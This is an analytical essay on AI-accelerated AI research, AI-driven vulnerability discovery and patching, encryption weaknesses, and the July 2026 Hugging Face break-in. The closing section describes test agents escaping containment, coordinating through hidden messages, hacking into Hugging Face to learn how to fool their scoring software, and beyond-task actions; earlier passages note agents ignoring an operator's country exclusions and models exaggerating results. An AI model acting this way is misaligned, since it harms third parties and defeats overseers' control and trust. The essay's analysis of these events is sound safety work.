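Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose conclusions some colleagues dispute, calculated how eight times as much code would affect research output. The simplest version uses a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*, where *M* is the factor by which code increases and *β* is the share of working time that coding took before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at one half, output is multiplied by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This assumes that AI gives no help with the other half of the job, such as thinking, writing and planning experiments.

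The result hardly changes if code is of little use without more of the other work. In that case, researchers would have moved their time away from coding. To produce eight times as much code anyway, they must have become far faster at it, which would have freed many hours for everything else. Other assumptions matter more:

| Assumption about the code | Increase in a researcher's output |
|---|---|
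| All code is equally useful | About 2.8 times |
| AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code | 2.3–2.7 times |
| The same, and AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8–2.1 times |

Kwa estimates about 2.5 times. The figure would be lower if staff are also producing code that is fun to make but barely useful, and higher if AI helps with the rest of their work.

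When AI makes a company's researchers more productive, its research speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a formula proposed by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. Under this formula, making researchers 2.5 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7. To double the speed of research, AI would have to make them about 3.5 times as productive.

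Computing power is growing as well, roughly threefold a year by Kwa's estimate. If it grew eightfold over two years while researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would run about five times as fast, but AI assistance alone would only have doubled its speed. Outside institutions have to cope with the whole increase, including the part that AI assistance didn't cause.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

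The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

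The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the gap may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

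METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If AI accounts for 80% of a 90% increase in speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure from Kwa's central estimate. One calculation starts from lines of code and the other from test scores, but the ranges are so wide that the match could be luck.

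*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The speed-up so far has come from people working with AI. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot fully check these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the information could speed up other developers, may justify the redaction, but the public has to rely on METR's judgement. Halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Anthropic largely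 set the terms on which METR saw its data, whereas federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes.

If the pace of progress in models doubled, institutions would find it much harder to adapt. A regulator that takes two years to write a rule would finish it after four years' worth of progress at the old pace. This would be true even without a sudden jump or a fully automated laboratory.

### A threshold met on expectation

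Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development. In April 2026 the company wrote that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. In its public risk report in August, it described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

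METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

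It is reasonable to base an early warning on expected speed, because a threshold based only on observed speed would be crossed too late. But a declaration based on expectation adds little to the evidence that a doubling has already happened. It does show that a company with more information than any outsider expects the acceleration to continue.

Anthropic had assessed this risk poorly before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own tests, but not the argument for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. People in the wider debate can easily overlook this possibility too,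 because they often ask only whether full recursive self-improvement will arrive.

### Tasks that double in length every few months

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time skilled people need to do it. METR gives models the same tasks, fits a curve to their success rate against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon does not necessarily work for ten hours, and it may fail at many ten-hour tasks unlike the ones METR tested.

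In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks now double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. Under the earlier trend, horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little over threefold a year. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR can check.

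The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The individual horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low if those estimates are off by as much as people's speeds typically differ.

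Equal proportional increases in time horizon also do not always mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range around 2024, so part of the early rise was less impressive than it looked. This does not apply to more recent gains, which are above that range.

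A larger doubt is whether success on test tasks carries over to real research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with new data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons estimated by extending METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. A long time horizon is therefore a bad guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can take over, though METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic rests on separate data.

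### What the agents cannot yet do

The evidence becomes weaker as people leave more of the research to AI. Anthropic gave its models a program that trains a small AI model and asked them to make it run faster. The goal and score were fixed in advance, and each model could change the code, time it and try again. In less than a year, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold to 52-fold, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, and that real training has not sped up nearly as much.

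A second Anthropic experiment left more decisions to AI agents. They had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an unsolved problem in AI safety. The agents designed all the experiments themselves and recovered 97% of the difference between poor and ideal supervision, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

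Epoch AI set a harder test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed, which the models had not seen. Both fell far short despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both exaggerated their results. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but those papers' authors rejected both results.

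METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement, such as one in which models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to assess (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

| What the AI had to do | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make training code faster | Anthropic | 52-fold improvement, against 4-fold for a person in four to eight hours |
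| Design experiments on a given problem | Anthropic | 97% of the gap closed, against 23% for two people |
| Invent a new training method | Epoch AI | 15% of the human method's gain for one model, 2% for the other |
| Answer an unpublished research question | Kirgis and colleagues | Original authors rejected both attempts |
| Design a useful new test of AI | METR | METR's staff found none useful |

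Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed the move towards more creative tests. These results support his and Narayanan's expectation that AI will take over research gradually, starting with work that is easy to score.

Anthropic thinks judgement may improve the way other skills do. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether Claude's choice was better than the researcher's. It rated the best Claude model's choice higher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% the following April, so newer models did improve. But the researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 others where the researcher's choice was strong, Claude's was rated higher only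 about 20% of the time, which gives a better idea of how far the models still have to go.

### Does each round make the next one faster?

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement speeds up research enough that the next one arrives sooner, even though the next one is usually harder to find.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the loop in which AI already helps to improve AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, that each further step takes far more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their current pace. The essay appeared in September 2026, and METR's report has since weakened its argument that there was no sign of acceleration. Naam's main calculation could still be right, because a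 company can double its speed once without entering a self-sustaining loop.

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, expects in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve, because some of the gain is lost at every stage of the loop in which AI helps improve AI. Agents are good at improving one score, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging what the model already does well. Each additional agent also helps less. One researcher can usefully direct three or four at once, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks every day. Similar models tend to try similar solutions, and people still decide which projects get the computing power.

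The weakest of the three objections is that one person can direct only a limited number of agents. Anthropic reports that its agents already delegate hours of work to other agents, which takes some of the load off people. Lambert replies that AI managers will face the same problem. It is too early to tell whether he is right, but the other two objections don't depend on the answer.

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, the part of a job that nobody has sped up limits the speed of the whole. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on the newsletter Technologik, applies this to research that is 95% automated. If people did the remaining 5% at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast. That rules out an instant leap to superintelligence, but it would still be too fast for any legislature to keep up. If people still did half of the work, research could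 go at most twice as fast, so the argument depends on how much of the work is judgement. Anthropic estimates that setting research directions makes up less than a tenth of the work.

Computing power may be the firmer limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. METR's findings show that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. The second could still fail, because researchers with plenty of ideas but too little computing power must wait for their experiments. The pace of progress has roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power, which is evidence against a strict limit, though the shortage may come later.

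Davidson therefore now expects full automation of AI research sooner, but has become only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Even without one, automation would make progress two to three times as fast, a pace Davidson thinks society could not handle.

The outside economy can also slow the loop by limiting AI companies' revenue. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that revenue must eventually justify training costs, and that much of it comes from other people using the companies' models. This is the best reason to think that slow uptake elsewhere would restrain AI research too. The restraint would be delayed, because investors can pay for years of training in the hope of later sales.

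### How far Narayanan and Kapoor have moved

Narayanan and Kapoor originally treated the speed of research as almost irrelevant to their thesis. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, was surprised that they paid so little attention to recursive self-improvement, which was central to his view.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* replied in September 2025 that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would not lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design cannot remove the outside bottlenecks to building and using powerful AI. It also argued that AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving RSI and might be worse than other scientists at finding new approaches. But a footnote acknowledges that the whole normal technology thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely "if RSI is achieved".

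By July 2026, the exception had moved from a footnote to the opening argument of Narayanan's keynote, where it appeared as an "unless and until" clause about a discontinuity. Narayanan urged the audience to take the possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it". Narayanan also argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

This concedes little about the economy. Faster AI research does not shorten clinical trials or reorganise banks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also accepts that even fully automated AI research could not bring elections forward or reveal what a drug does over decades of use, and expects such bottlenecks to set the pace of change for most people.

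The change matters more for the general claim. The 2025 guide said the framework would hold "even in the face of" self-improvement, whereas the keynote says self-improvement could end it. Narayanan has not said how likely this is or what would count as a discontinuity. Anthropic's apparent doubling probably would not count, because it came through many small improvements and still depends on people. If so, progress could double repeatedly without formally contradicting the framework, while institutions had less time to respond at each step.

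*AI as Normal Technology*'s prediction of gradual automation has been half right. Companies have automated coding before experiments, and experiments before judgement, much as the prediction implies. But at one company the automated share of coding rose from almost nothing to more than 80% in 15 months, which leaves outsiders little time to react between stages. External limits on building AI, such as the supply of computing power, have not prevented this acceleration, though they may still cap it.

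The safety argument in "AI as Normal Technology" is more vulnerable than its economic argument, because research agents work inside the developer's own systems, where the barriers that slow wider uptake don't protect anyone. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still under evaluation.

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor planned to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They also hoped it would help measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. To measure that progress, it would need access to unreleased models, since a company can use a new model for research months before anyone outside can test it.

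## AI that finds software flaws

Narayanan and Kapoor's view that automated searches for software flaws favour defenders depends on defenders searching first. A company can search its own programs and repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged from the start that this balance between attackers and defenders could change, and they now think more capable agents may upset it.

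Finding a flaw protects the organisations that run the software only once programmers have written a repair, called a patch, and each organisation has installed it. AI has become much better at finding flaws since 2025, but most of the people who write and install patches still work at the same pace as before.

### From a testing aid to Mythos

In 2025 the evidence for the defenders' advantage was modest and came mainly from Google's use of language models to improve its software testing. Anthropic went much further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too dangerous to release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Mythos found 27-year-old bugs in code that people had thought secure, according to ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, an interview with two former US officials, one of whom advises Anthropic. Britain's AI Security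 Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos expert-level hacking challenges that no earlier model had solved, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that it succeeded 73% of the time.

The old bugs are better evidence than the challenges, which take place on practice systems built to be broken into. The bugs were in real code, and programmers had had 27 years to notice them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* rates Mythos strongest on widely used open-source code and major browsers, and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. In the British institute's tests, Mythos stalled on a simulated industrial network.

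By November, much smaller organisations were finding serious software flaws with the help of AI. Calif, a security start-up, used it to help find a bug in Java, one of the world's most widely used programming languages. Oracle, which owns Java, released a fix, and on 17 November US authorities urged organisations to install it, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). AI had also helped to find flaws in PHP, a language used by a large share of the world's websites. This evidence is stronger than an AI company's account of its own model, because other people had to fix the flaws.

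### Early access for about fifty organisations

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos to give defenders time to strengthen their systems (Goldman, *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap*, April 2026). Roughly 50 vetted organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, received access (*Security Digest*, 2026). OpenAI then started its own programme, which offers vetted defenders a model with fewer limits on security work. The heads of the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury called in the chief executives of six large banks to discuss what Mythos meant for the financial system.

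Early access combines nonproliferation and resilience, two policies that Narayanan and Kapoor usually treat as opposites. It temporarily limits who can obtain a powerful model so that defenders can build resilience in the meantime. Fifty organisations can protect a great many people if they maintain widely used software, since a repair to a popular phone or browser reaches most users automatically. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks who is left out when AI companies offer tools to defenders. A school district or a small hospital is unlikely to be a vetted partner.

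Access to Mythos did not guarantee that flaws were fixed. Resilient Cyber reported in the spring that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found remained unpatched. Many had been discovered recently, so the figure doesn't prove negligence, but it shows that a model can find flaws faster than programmers can fix them.

### A backlog that grows by 900 a month

Suppose researchers find 100 flaws a month in a company's software and its programmers fix 100. The backlog stays level. If AI raises discovery tenfold, to 1,000 a month, and the programmers still fix 100, the backlog grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 after a year. Doubling the number of programmers would only slow the growth to 800 a month.

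The real increase could be larger. Zorz (2026) reports in *National Life Group CISO expects more vulnerabilities in six months* that Becky Palmer, the security chief of the insurer National Life Group, expected more flaws in six months than in thirty years. That would be more than sixty times the average for a six-month period over those thirty years. The increase over recent years would be smaller, because researchers were already finding far more flaws than in the 1990s.

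A long backlog is not always more dangerous than a short one. Suppose the company's software contains 6,000 flaws and programmers add no new ones. At the old pace, the company finds and fixes the last flaw after five years. With AI, it finds all 6,000 in six months, has 5,400 left to repair, and still fixes the last one after five years. But the complete list lets it fix the worst flaws first. If one flaw in 50 is severe, AI finds 20 severe ones a month, and programmers who can fix 100 a month can repair those as they are found.

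This is the advantage Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, and it holds as long as nobody else has the list of flaws. An attacker with a similar model can compile much the same list, and needs only one serious flaw that the company has not yet fixed.

Somebody also has to work out which flaws are severe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has long added details such as severity to the public records of known flaws, but *Security Digest* reported in April that NIST was cutting back on this work and leaving the industry to organise itself. A public institution was therefore doing less of this work while AI was making it more important.

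### What AI-written patches change

AI can also write patches to fix flaws. If it raised the number of fixes in the example from 100 to 1,000 a month, the backlog would stop growing. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is "not quite as good" at creating patches as at exploiting flaws. People also have to check that a patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else. At Anthropic, code review became the bottleneck once Claude wrote most of the code, and software companies that rely on AI-written patches could easily have the same problem.

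Faster repair also moves work from the software company to its customers. If a hospital installs each patch 30 days after its release, and its suppliers release 100 a month, about 100 patches are waiting at any time. If the suppliers release 1,000 a month, about 1,000 are waiting, and the hospital would have to install each one within three days to get back to 100.

Waiting to install a patch has also become riskier. A published patch gives attackers a clue about the flaw it repairs, which increases the danger for organisations that have not yet installed it. Google reported in November that criminals were using language models to study patches for these clues.

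### Deadlines of a week or a month

Companies often give themselves 7 or 30 days to install a patch. Attackers can now move faster than that (Ezra and Zhang, *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, 2026). On 31 August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program through two flaws made public four days earlier. The agents broke into their first victim in under four hours. The campaign reached 395 organisations in 48 countries, and half of them were schools. A school that planned to patch within seven days could easily have been among them.

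The attacker used a cheap open-weight model, which anyone can download. Withholding Mythos from the public could not have prevented the attack, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about nonproliferation. The attack also weakens their expectation that defenders will find flaws before attackers do. The agents also failed to follow their operator's list of 28 countries to avoid, so the attacker did not fully control them.

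Fast patching would not have been enough against the PHP flaws in October. Ezra and Zhang write that details leaked early and that attackers were trying the flaws on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out. Their article appeared in a venture capital firm's newsletter, and technology investors have reasons to stress the urgency, but the underlying observations come from Amazon and from GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks on the internet.

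Organisations have understandable reasons for taking longer. Ybarra Llamas (2026) explains in *The new cybersecurity asymmetry* that installing a patch on a live payment system requires testing, coordination and formal approval. But Dave Farquhar, who has spent almost 25 years finding and fixing flaws in corporate networks, writes in *Why Johnny Can't Patch* (2026) that sometimes a colleague will not let staff install an update, and sometimes the staff don't want to. Between late October and 20 November, staff had to deal with prominent flaws in PHP, the web server Nginx, the programming languages Ruby and Java, and then PHP again.

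These delays resemble those Narayanan and Kapoor describe in AI adoption. A better model does not remove a manager's veto or shorten the approval process. Such delays postpone benefits to the economy, but in security they leave known flaws open for longer. Ybarra Llamas recommends asking what an attacker could still reach while the organisation waits, and limiting that access helps even when no patch exists.

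### The outages of November 2026

Patching too quickly has costs of its own. In November 2026 a series of failures disrupted large American organisations within a week, and many people suspected AI or a coordinated attack. Grantham-Philips and colleagues collected the explanations that the organisations and officials gave:

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | A failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix begun in the summer |
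| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Flights nationwide, for more than four hours | A malfunction in the agency's network |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transfers between accounts | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | The App Store, Apple Music and customer support | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified messages | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency; security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

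The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own failure, and nobody has shown that the outages had a common AI cause.

The NSA case comes closest to showing a link to AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after October's PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, including at the NSA. AI had helped find the PHP flaws, so it contributed indirectly by giving staff an urgent repair to install. The agency's own description of scheduled maintenance is compatible with this, since maintenance often includes patching.

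Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, finds the outages more alarming because they were not attacks. They show how much damage ordinary software changes can do. The hospital that cuts its installation time from 30 days to three has less time for testing, so it may lower its risk of a break-in but raise its risk of breaking its own systems. That is probably a good trade for most office software, because an organisation can restore a failed email server but cannot recall stolen records. It is harder to justify for equipment that prevents aircraft collisions or keeps patients alive.

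### Which systems stay exposed

*What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, an April 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicted that defence would probably win eventually where software is easy to patch and verify, as it is in phones, web browsers and major internet services. Software in cars, electrical transformers, and old banking and airline systems is not as easy to patch and verify. The essay also said there might be a few years of constant hacks before companies learn to patch continuously.

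*Anthropic Mythos* (2026), published on the entrepreneur Steve Blank's website, is more pessimistic about the cost. It argues that attackers have the advantage for now and that less prominent software will stay unpatched for years. If AI-designed attacks keep improving exponentially, defenders will have to increase their investment at the same rate rather than spend once. The article also expresses the hope that better defensive AI will eventually restore a balance.

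Mythos's weakness on old and industrial systems is somewhat reassuring, because these systems take the longest to repair. But the Cloud Security Alliance warns that an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise the model lacks. Some existing protections only make an attack slow and tedious, and they lose much of their value when AI can easily do the tedious work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim therefore holds up best for large companies that search their own code and update their products automatically, and much less well for schools, hospitals and utilities that wait for someone else's patch and then install it by hand. For these slower organisations, slow institutional change is a large part of the risk, though Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to leave time for managing AI's risks.

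### Weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption

In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) warned in September that public-key encryption, which keeps messages and web browsing private, depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. A company can patch a faulty program, but a weakness in the mathematics of encryption affects every program that uses that encryption.

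Less than three months later, in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing models they had not yet released. They said that the weaknesses had always existed and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported them promptly to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They did not name the affected algorithms. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had already advised people to assume that the problem affects RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, two of the most common kinds.

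The NSA had responded publicly on 2 December, three days before the joint statement, by telling operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. It also wants systems that let operators easily replace one algorithm with another, ahead of a 1 January deadline, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). Eight large technology companies urged other organisations to switch as soon as possible.

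The NSA described "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but three agencies, including the NSA, said the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not explain the difference. Both statements could be true, because the NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later, and switching to new encryption will not protect messages they have already copied.

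The response partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024 and that government deadlines for adopting them run to 2035. Planners were preparing for quantum computers, but the new standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses that AI has found, so organisations have a replacement ready. They have much less time to adopt it than they expected. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own migration forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, but few hospitals or ministries could do the same.

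The findings fit less well with the premise that harm arises when people deploy AI. The models had not yet been released when they helped produce knowledge that could endanger systems around the world if it leaked. Slow adoption would not have reduced that danger.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a handful of AI companies, so a slowdown would not stop adversaries from making them. She also thinks cryptography becomes trustworthy by surviving attempts to break it. Her example is another Anthropic result, published on 30 November, which describes a quantum attack on some of the lattice-based schemes used in post-quantum encryption. The attack would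 need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use today, and Goldwasser welcomes the result as a chance to choose stronger designs.

Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the AI companies that quote her also benefit if governments leave their research alone. Her argument still has merit, because the discoveries prompted a faster move to safer encryption. Its strength depends on how far other researchers are behind American ones. If they are a few months behind, slowing American research would mostly delay the warning. If they are years behind, slowing it might let more organisations finish switching before anyone finds the next weakness.

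Secrecy also has a drawback by Goldwasser's own reasoning. She attributes the strength of modern cryptography to open inquiry and independent review, and outside cryptographers cannot review findings that two companies and the US government keep secret.

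## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, unreleased AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". The encryption findings were dangerous only if they leaked, but the break-in directly damaged another company. No customer had adopted the agents, so the break-in is hard to reconcile with the premise that harm arises when people deploy AI.

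### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an AI system can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The system must retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove that the attack worked. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it ran them without the safeguards its products use to block dangerous hacking. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone.

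Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the AI safety group Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

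OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents already had a way to produce the right answer to any task. In the reasoning they wrote out before acting, the agents expected the scoring software to check how they had obtained each answer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

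METR's explanation is better supported than the other because it draws on about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote. But its three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, and they left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine and could redact non-public information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. In a shorter post with the same title as the report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, adds that the agents under investigation rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They directed their efforts to hide the cheating at the scoring software.

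The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private collections of source code and gained access to five customer datasets. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* notes that these datasets apparently related to hacking tests, and that Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or software.

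### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed at around the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about the agents | Staff traced it to the hacking test, and advised that they need not stop it |
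| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Testing continued |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Testing continued |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Investigated and stopped the test |
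| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had found and contained the intrusion itself, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses that OpenAI learned of its own agents' role only a week after the attack.

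### The case that this was poor containment

Kapoor and Narayanan can cite the table in support of their view. Stopping the test on 27 June or 5 July would have prevented the break-in and required no new science. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, and found that these could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. OpenAI produced these figures itself after the event, but they fit the view that ordinary engineering makes a large difference.

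The limited damage also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Recorded Future considers most of the techniques used familiar to security specialists. Hugging Face's defences worked before the developer's did, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of protection placed where harm occurs. They treat the incident mainly as a security failure. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and think extra money spent on control would prevent more such incidents than the same money spent on alignment.

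The way people describe the event may also cause some of the alarm. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objects to phrases such as "rogue agency", arguing that they misdirect public concern and mislead lawmakers. An article in Lawfare adds that OpenAI's account of the break-in also advertised its models, though it does not suggest that OpenAI staged anything. Both points help guard against exaggeration, but an agent does not need humanlike motives to take over someone else's servers, and Hugging Face's own investigation confirms that such a takeover happened.

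### The case that control failed too early

Critics reply that OpenAI did try to contain the agents. Policy Gradients' *Control Failure* calls the ban on internet access OpenAI's strongest and simplest safeguard, but the ban failed. After OpenAI found the first intrusion into its systems, it repaired the service that the agents had misused, but they were back on the internet within two days of the rebuilt service going online. The repair was a normal response to a normal security problem, and it only briefly delayed thousands of agents that kept trying.

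The break-in also had causes beyond the test environment. OpenAI's review found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating, and that serious unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply during one training run. METR reports that agents joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their task. Better containment would have kept this behaviour inside OpenAI but not eliminated it.

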